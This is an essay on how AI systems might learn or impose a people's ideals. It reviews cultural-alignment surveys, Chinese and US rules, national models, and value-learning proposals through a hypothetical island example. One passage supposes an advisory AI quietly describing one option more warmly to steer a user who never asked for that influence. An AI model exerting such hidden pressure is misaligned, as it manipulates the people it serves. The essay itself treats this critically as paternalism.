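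An average also hides minorities. If half a country scores divorce 1, meaning it is never justifiable, and the other half scores it 10, the average is 5.5, a score nobody gave. Daryani and colleagues asked the models for the whole spread of answers but then averaged it to place each country on the map. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) improves on this by comparing models with social groups as well as countries, using a survey of 29 European countries and Israel. But a survey still misses people who have left the country, as Bhutan's survey did.

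Surveys are a good way to find some of a model's errors about a people, such as describing most Egyptians as indifferent to religion. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that comparing models with survey statistics is altogether the wrong way to assess cultural alignment. But a good score is not evidence that the model has learned what Egyptians admire.

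Researchers often do not say which of these things they want. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making AI behave in socially desirable ways and found a cluster of 16 on culture. Some of these 16 represented a culture by surveys of cultural dimensions, by scenarios, or by the distribution of a population's answers. Others adapted a system to local sensitivities without defining culture. Papers throughout the review often left unclear whose judgments counted and why. A test of whether a chatbot offends people in Jakarta may be adequate for that purpose without providing any evidence about an Indonesian ideal.

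### A state's list of values

A government can write down an ideal for its people instead of inferring one from a survey. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require those who provide or use such services to uphold the "core socialist values". The Communist Party set out these twelve values in 2012. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness are for the individual. The last four describe a kind of person, so they amount to an official national type.

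Article 4 of the measures also forbids, among other things, content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. It requires providers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and sex. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organizations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there.

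A draft from April 2023 said that generated content should *embody* the core socialist values. Taken literally, that would have required even a recipe to express values such as patriotism or friendliness. The final text drops this wording. Under regulators' guidance from 2024, providers must test their models on questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. They must also test it on harmless questions about subjects such as China's political system, culture, history and national heroes. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so a provider can't comply by blocking every sensitive subject. The guidance's list under core socialist values consists of ways to violate them, so a chatbot could pass without ever encouraging anybody to be dedicated or friendly.

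The United States has used its purchasing power instead. An executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology to exclude. Officials still have to decide what counts as neutral, although the order describes the rule as removing an outlook rather than adding one. Neither government's rule depends on evidence that its people share the outlook the rule favours.

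### Models with a national purpose

Other projects begin with language. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops a family of models called SEA-LION for the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia, which the programme thinks Western models represent badly. Such a model might be able to explain how a young Javanese person should address an elder, or which dishes suit a Muslim wedding. But a foreign diplomat can be fluent in a language and its customs without sharing the people's ideals, and the same fluency doesn't commit a model to any view about whether young people *ought* to defer to their elders.

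The developers of AceGPT, an Arabic model from 2023, also trained it further on Arabic text and then rewarded answers that suited local culture and values. Nguyen and Ahmad tested a small version but could not place it on the map, because it would not answer the question about national pride. When they filled the gap with the middle of the scale, only as an illustration, its nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They asked every question in English, so the model might look more Arab in Arabic. But AceGPT was built on Llama 2, an American model, and AI Singapore has also built on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. A national project that starts from a foreign model also inherits the outlook that model has already learned.

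Russian companies' models do not stand out as especially traditional either. If we average Didenko and colleagues' English results across the four roles, GPT-5 picked the option that usually carried the secular or freer value about 58 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for GigaChat-2-Max and 67 percent for YandexGPT. No Russians answered the same scenarios, so we don't know which model is closest to them. An earlier study by the same group found that Yandex's and GigaChat's models made individualist choices in some situations and collectivist ones in others, and an average would make this mix look like moderation.

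Chinese models show most clearly that a model can be fluent without adopting an official ideal. All three Qwen2.5 models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell on the self-expression side of the map. The researchers ran downloadable copies in English, outside the public services that China's rules cover, so this result doesn't show that the rules have failed. In "Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works" (2025), *Wired* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's own app blocked answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Some of the blocking came from a filter in the app and disappeared when people ran the same model elsewhere, but some came from the training and remained.

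## How should a value-learning system treat a group's ideal?

A government that filters a chatbot has decided whose ideal the chatbot will serve. Researchers who want AI systems to learn values from people must also decide this, and they disagree about what a system should do when some members of a group reject the group's ideal.

Suppose that seventy of a hundred islanders think every young person should spend a year with the fleet, and the other thirty reject this ideal. The island's council installs an AI system that advises school leavers on what to do next and decides which of them get a grant to train for a trade. One of the thirty, a girl who wants to become a surveyor, can ignore the system's advice. But if it refuses grants to anyone who has not been to sea, she has to follow the ideal to get one, even though she rejects it.

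### Adding up preferences

The simplest system asks all hundred islanders which answers and decisions they prefer and combines their replies. Developers do roughly this when they train a model on people's choices between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) argues from two theorems that no democratic version of this method can align a model with everybody.

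The first theorem is Kenneth Arrow's. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow thought that a reasonable rule should meet four conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- If the first option is above the second and the second above the third, the first is above the third.
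- No single person's preferences always prevail.

He proved that no rule can meet all four for every possible set of individual rankings. The islanders can run into this difficulty even though seventy of them agree that everyone should serve. Suppose half of the seventy want a compulsory year at sea. The other half think the sea is too dangerous to force on anyone and want three compulsory years in the harbour offices. The remaining thirty want a free choice, but if they had to serve, they would prefer one year to three.

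| | 35 islanders | 35 islanders | 30 islanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sea | Harbour | Free choice |
| Second | Harbour | Free choice | Sea |
| Last | Free choice | Sea | Harbour |

A majority of 65 prefers the sea to the harbour, 70 prefer the harbour to a free choice, and 65 prefer a free choice to the sea. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the voting order decides the result. Mishra reasonably wants developers to publish the voting rules they use.

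But Arrow's theorem does not explain what goes wrong for the surveyor. If the only options are compulsory service and free choice, majority rule works and the thirty lose. The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that adds up strengths of preference, because Arrow's rules use only rankings. With the same strengths as before, 2 for each of the seventy and 4 for each dissenter, the thirty lose again. Training can then make the defeat almost total. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, at the same common setting, a model trained on raters with a 70 percent majority would give the majority's answer about 4,800 times for every time it gave the other.

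The second theorem, Sen's, shows that unanimity and individual rights can conflict. Mishra infers from it that a democratic procedure can't protect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater, and that developers should build separate models for particular groups and tasks. This goes further than the theorem, because Sen's proof concerns a single choice for the whole community, whereas a chatbot can answer each person differently. The girl can ask about surveying while her neighbour asks about knots, and nobody needs to rank the two conversations. The grants are a harder case because the council has one budget and one rule, so a separate model for the thirty would give them better advice but wouldn't get the girl a grant.

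Aggregation at least counts the thirty, and anyone can check the sum. It doesn't depend on any of the three claims about a people's ideal, because it treats the ideal as one more thing that people want. But if the council lets the total decide what is good for the girl, she has no other standard to appeal to and is as badly off as under the source claim.

### What people would want if they were wiser

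The islanders might want something else if they understood the matter better. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. He defined this as what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together" (quoted in Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024). Only wishes that converge count, and the AI should extrapolate and interpret them as we would want it to.

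A system of this kind would have to know each person well enough to predict what she would want after changes that have not happened, rather than add up present preferences. The phrase about the people we wished we were covers ideals of the self, because an islander who wishes he were braver counts as the braver man. The phrase about growing up together covers the group's ideal, and it should worry the thirty. If they had grown up farther together with the seventy, they might have come to love the sea, or the seventy might have learned to leave them alone. The result could easily depend on whose schools they had all attended. If the system modeled everyone as having attended the majority's schools, it would reach agreement by leaving the minority's distinct views out of the prediction.

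The proposal still has advantages for the girl. The seventy may believe that only the sea teaches courage, and might give up compulsory service if they knew this was false. If the seventy would still want it and the thirty would still object, their wishes do not converge, and the system has no grounds to make her serve. The group in Yudkowsky's proposal is also all of humankind, so seventy islanders could not decide the matter by outnumbering thirty others.

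In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) object to the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom would end up agreeing, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace without contradiction, and they think it is probably false, because deep disagreements persist among people who have more education and more time to think. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody has lived in the conditions Yudkowsky describes, and his proposal needs agreement only on the matters on which the AI acts. But if the islanders would not agree about service, the system can give the council no guidance on grants, and if it predicts that they would agree, nobody on the island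 can check the prediction.

This proposal treats the islanders' present ideal as a clue, possibly a misleading one, to what they would want. That is close to the evidence claim. The girl could also repeat the complaint Hobhouse made on behalf of John Jones, that a will she would have after becoming a different person is not yet her will.

### Asking for reasons

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think the problem starts earlier, with what a system records. A ranking shows that the seventy want everyone to go to sea, but not why. If the system stores a slogan instead, it has to guess what the slogan means whenever a new case comes up. They recommend thick models of value, which record values and norms in a structured form, along with the reasons for them and the context in which they apply. They compare this structure to a grammar, which limits what counts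 as a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like. For example, a system might accept something as a norm only if the community practises it.

A thick model is clearly better than a list of preferences at representing shared practices. It would record that people in a community bow to show respect, while the list would record only that they like to bow. Edelman and colleagues also describe AI moderators that ban members of a minority for using an old slur as a badge of identity. A moderator that understood why the rule against slurs exists could tell this use from an insult.

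The best-developed example is Klingefjord and colleagues' moral graph. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI should answer a hard question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If he replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what he would attend to when making such a choice. His answers go on a card, which leaves out anything that matters to him only as a means to something else. GPT-4 then writes short stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's, and participants judge whether that person has become wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. They rank the values by the method Google invented for web pages, so a value ranks high if arrows lead to it from other high-ranking values.

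They tried this with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and three deliberately divisive questions. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 percent produced a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. In a survey afterwards, 89.1 percent said they felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 percent thought its position was fair. The graph did better on such questions than a rival process in which people vote on one another's written statements.

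To look for signs that the method brings out expertise, the researchers also examined 60 conversations in which the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these, which they named "Informed Autonomy", rose in the ranking as more people's judgments were added, although it fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This would be an advantage over voting, because experienced people could persuade the rest without first being named as experts. But it is weak evidence, because it is one example and the value came up in only 22 percent of the 60 conversations, or about 13. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues admit they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. They also had not trained a model on the graph, so participants had approved of a diagram and might feel differently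 about a system that used it.

On the island, the chatbot would ask one of the seventy what he looks for when he tells a boy to go to sea. He might mention chances to rely on a crew and to keep one's head in danger, while the girl's father might mention work that uses what a child does well. Both might then agree that it is wiser to look for a challenge that suits the particular child, and everyone would get better advice. But the quarrel was about whether everybody must serve, and that demand is not on any card because the interview turned it into something more personal. If the two sides don't find a value they both think wiser, the seventy draw the arrow because they are the majority. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts are simply about who wins, and suggest separate models or a vote for those. The thirty would still be a minority facing the same demand.

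The moral graph fits the evidence claim, since any value may turn out to be less wise than another. Edelman and colleagues' account of norms is closer to the membership claim, because what counts as showing respect depends on what people in the group do. They describe work on thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

### A different assistant for each community

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write here for themselves, ask how people who will keep disagreeing can live together, rather than looking for an answer that all hundred islanders could share. They compare society to a patchwork quilt and think an AI system should behave to suit the patch it is in. An assistant for comedy writers, for example, should not talk like one for technical support. They recommend giving systems plenty of information about their surroundings and letting them keep learning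 from people's approval and disapproval. They would divide authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators, and let each community shape the norms of the systems it uses "while respecting broader societal constraints".

This could help many of the thirty. Suppose 60 islanders live around the harbour, where 55 hold the ideal, and 40 live inland, where only 15 do. A single assistant with the majority's outlook suits 70 people. If each district chooses its own, the assistants suit 55 people at the harbour and 25 inland, or 80 in total. But the five dissenters at the harbour are no better off, and the 15 inland believers now have an assistant that does not share their outlook.

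The grants depend on the broader constraints, and on this island the seventy would set those too. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that groups' norms often bind outsiders, and that a society can be stable because people obey laws they dislike. One of their examples is the U.S. federal government's enforcement of desegregation, which used coercion to protect a minority. But southern states had also used coercion for decades to maintain segregation. Anyone whose main aim is to prevent destructive conflict needs a further reason to prefer desegregation. Leibo and colleagues can answer that they oppose concentrating power in one group, as segregation did. This is a good answer, but it relies on a standard that a local majority does not set and may reject.

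Learning from disapproval is also risky for the thirty, who can express less of it than the seventy. Leibo and colleagues themselves doubt that people can reliably tell important rules from "silly" ones, because breaking either kind brings the same punishment. A system that learned from punishment would have the same difficulty, and might treat whistling on deck as seriously as abandoning a crewmate.

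For a community inside a larger society, their proposal has the form of the membership claim, limited by the larger society's constraints. But they think those constraints are also human inventions. Although they deny that this makes them relativists, their proposal comes close to the source claim for a people with no larger society above it.

### Helping someone and making someone

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They distinguish consented guidance, in which a person authorizes a system to help her act on her own higher aims, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets those aims for her.

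A boy who wants to be a captain may ask the system to wake him at five, drill him in navigation and remind him of his ambition when he feels like giving up. He got the ideal from his people, but the request is his, and the system can be quite strict with him as long as he can call it off. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest judging such help partly by whether users learn to do without it, so a good assistant would leave him able to navigate alone. The girl, however, has not authorized the system to withhold her grant. The seventy cannot authorize it for her, because a person's request can authorize a system to be strict only with that person. This holds even if the seventy say that they, too, have asked for help in living by their ideal, since it is of a people who *all* go to sea.

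A less clear case is a system that advises the girl on surveying but always describes the sea a little more warmly, so that she might change her mind. This doesn't force her, but she has not asked for the influence and cannot easily detect it. Laukkonen and colleagues count hidden pressure towards a favored set of values as paternalism even when it is well meant. If she asks what her people admire, the system can inform her without pressing her to obey the ideal, by telling her truthfully that most of them admire sailors, that about three in ten don't, and what each side's reasons are.

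Laukkonen and colleagues want to combine shared base models with local adaptation, so that communities as well as users can say what flourishing means. If a community and one of its members disagree, one of them has to give way. Laukkonen and colleagues ask whether individuals, communities, companies, democratic institutions or some combination of these have the standing to decide. But they would anchor systems only to values that leave room for freedom and for different ways of life, though they admit that some traditions rank such values below stability or authority.

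The seventy can fairly complain that this is not neutral. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that no design can be neutral between fundamentally opposed values. But the two sides stand to lose different things. Under this limit, the seventy can still go to sea, teach their children the songs and argue with the thirty, whereas under the council's rule the girl loses either a year of her life or her training. This proposal comes closest of all to the membership claim because it lets the ideal shape what is good for the boy who lives by it, though only within a limit that the islanders did not choose.

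### What the council could justify to her

If no system is neutral, the people who choose a system's principles owe an explanation to those who have to live with them. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, propose that developers align AI with principles that result from fair processes. They argue that it is not enough for a system to follow people's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because these standards give too little guidance when a system affects many parties and rest on the wrong kind of justification. On this view, the council has to give the girl a reason that treats her claim fairly, and can't just say that the system did what the council intended.

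A familiar suggestion is that a process is fair if people choose principles without knowing which side they will be on. This may not help someone who objects to compulsory service. If a chooser wants the highest expected satisfaction, she will value compulsory service at 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and free choice at 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so she will choose compulsory service. The ratio is the same as when we added up the preferences. To reach a different result, she has to give extra weight to the worst position, or deny that people's wishes about someone else's life give them any claim on that person.

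The abstract of *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on the moral importance of randomness in algorithmic decisions, takes a different approach. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Where people have unequal claims to something that can't be divided, one could hold a lottery that gives stronger claims better odds. If we treated all the islanders' preferences as claims, free choice would have a 120 in 260 chance of winning, or about 46 percent. That is better for the thirty than certain defeat. But it would be strange to draw lots over whether the girl must go to sea when each young person could decide individually. A lottery makes more sense for the grants, if there are too few for everyone who deserves one.

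An AI system might also simulate the bargain that the islanders would reach, an approach known as resource-rational contractualism. But the seventy could hold out for what they want because they control the fleet and the budget. For that reason, it seems better to use the modified version that Gabriel and Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, which centres on impartial deliberation.

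The main difficulty is that people disagree about fairness as well as about the sea. The seventy may think a majority vote is as fair as any process can be. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarizes an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov against three current methods: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on written principles. They think none of these gives a model's controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree about morality. A council that claimed to have found a fair process would have to show that its process did better than these methods.

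Gabriel and Keeling's approach does not require any of the three claims, because it concerns what people may do to one another rather than what is good for them. An islander could believe that the girl's life will be worse if she stays ashore and still admit that he can't justify the rule to her.

On the island, the proposals compare like this:

| Proposal | What it collects | How it combines it | What the thirty get | Nearest claim |
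|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference aggregation | Rankings or strengths of preference | A vote or a sum | Defeat, if they are few enough | None, but the total is final |
| Extrapolated volition | Predictions of wiser wishes | Acts where they converge | Protection, if they would still object | Evidence |
| Moral graph | Values and judgments of wisdom | Arrows set by majorities | Better advice, perhaps the same rule | Evidence |
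| Community customization | Local norms, approval and disapproval | Separate settings within shared limits | Their own assistant, if they form a community | Membership or source |
| Positive alignment | Users' and communities' own aims | Local adaptation that leaves room for pluralism | Help with their own aims | Membership |
| Fair processes | People's claims | Principles that all can accept as fair | A justification, or no rule | None |

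### Who counts as one of us

Every figure in the island example depends on who counts as an islander. If we include forty people who rejected the ideal and moved to the mainland, the seventy who hold it drop from 70 percent to exactly half. If we count only the inland district, those who hold the ideal are a minority. A system that reports "the islanders' ideal" relies on somebody's answer to the question of who counts, usually without anyone having asked the people concerned.

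Researchers often settle whose judgment counts by deciding whom to recruit. In the moral graph trial, the question about abortion came from a Christian girl, and a sample of Americans judged the replies. One could argue that Christians, women, or members of her own church should have judged them instead, and each group might have produced a different graph. Yudkowsky avoids choosing a group by including everyone, but then the people who know most about life on a small island have almost no say in what the system concludes about it.

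Schmer-Galunder points out that anthropologists once classified peoples largely in the service of colonial governments, and she thinks AI researchers risk repeating their mistakes. She wants the communities that a system affects to have the authority to interpret their own values. This is better than leaving it to a laboratory, but somebody has to speak for each community, and it will probably be the elders. It seems safer to let each person tell the system which groups she belongs to, and for which purposes. A Catholic nurse may want the system to use her church's view about abortion and her profession's view about painkillers, but neither group's view about her holidays.

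### Leaving

If the girl finds the council's assistant tiresome, she can switch to another, and the seventy can keep theirs. This is much easier than leaving the island, and it may be enough when the assistant only gives advice. But switching helps her less the more a single system decides, because the rule about grants applies to her whichever assistant she uses. If her only way out is to emigrate, she may have to give up her family, her friends and perhaps her language. Kymlicka compared this sacrifice to a vow of poverty, and the council has no right to demand it of her.

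Leibo and colleagues' proposal also creates a privacy risk, because a system needs to know a great deal about where people are, what roles they have and what their community practises in order to behave appropriately. A council that could see this information would have a list of the dissenters who had opted out of the ideal. Leibo and colleagues recognize the risk and suggest remedies such as keeping the data on the user's own device. For the thirty, such protection is as important as the right to opt out, because people will rarely use that right if their neighbours can find out.

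### Keeping an ideal after its time

An AI system that had learned Quebec's ideal in 1955 and then advised young people for twenty years would have kept recommending a Catholic way of life that many of them were giving up. Current models already describe countries as they were several years ago, but the greater danger is that a system's outdated advice might slow a change it has not detected.

This could happen without any force. Suppose the council's system always gives the majority's advice, and in each generation it wins over one in ten of the young people who would otherwise have rejected the ideal. After five generations, the share who reject it falls from 30 to about 18 percent. A new survey would show growing support, and developers might make the advice firmer in response, although nobody had discovered anything new in favor of the sea. The system's own writing could make things worse.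 Schmer-Galunder cites research showing that models trained repeatedly on text by other models lose more and more of the variety in the original. If islanders wrote their speeches and school essays with the system's help, the thirty's way of putting things might disappear from the record while some people still held their view.

Frequent surveys would help with aggregation, but they would not show whether people had changed their minds on their own or because of the system's advice. Leibo and colleagues want systems to adapt continually, which is clearly better than training them once. But a system that adapts to disapproval will usually favor the old norm for too long, because the first people to depart from a norm are punished. A system that follows extrapolated volition might instead act too early, on an ideal that the islanders would reach only after fifty years of argument, and so deprive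 them of the chance to have that argument.

Thick models have an advantage here, because a system that records the reason for an ideal can detect when that reason no longer applies. Edelman and colleagues point out that a list of preferences makes the abolition of slavery look like a mere change of taste, although people had reasons for it that we can still examine. If the islanders began to prize seafaring because their soil was too poor to feed them, a system that had recorded this could check, once the soil improved, whether everyone still needed to go to sea. The moral graph might well lose this information, though, because its cards leave out whatever people value only as a means, including the need for fish. The card would record only courage and the trust of a crew, so the islanders could not use it to see that their rule was out of date.

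Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could one day propose new values and arrows for people to check. People would have to judge proposals from a system that might be much better than they are at making a change sound wise. They could protect themselves to some extent by requiring the council to reopen its rules at fixed intervals, and by asking those who have lived both ways, such as sailors who came ashore and clerks who went to sea. They would also need some islanders who had never followed the system's advice to compare themselves with.
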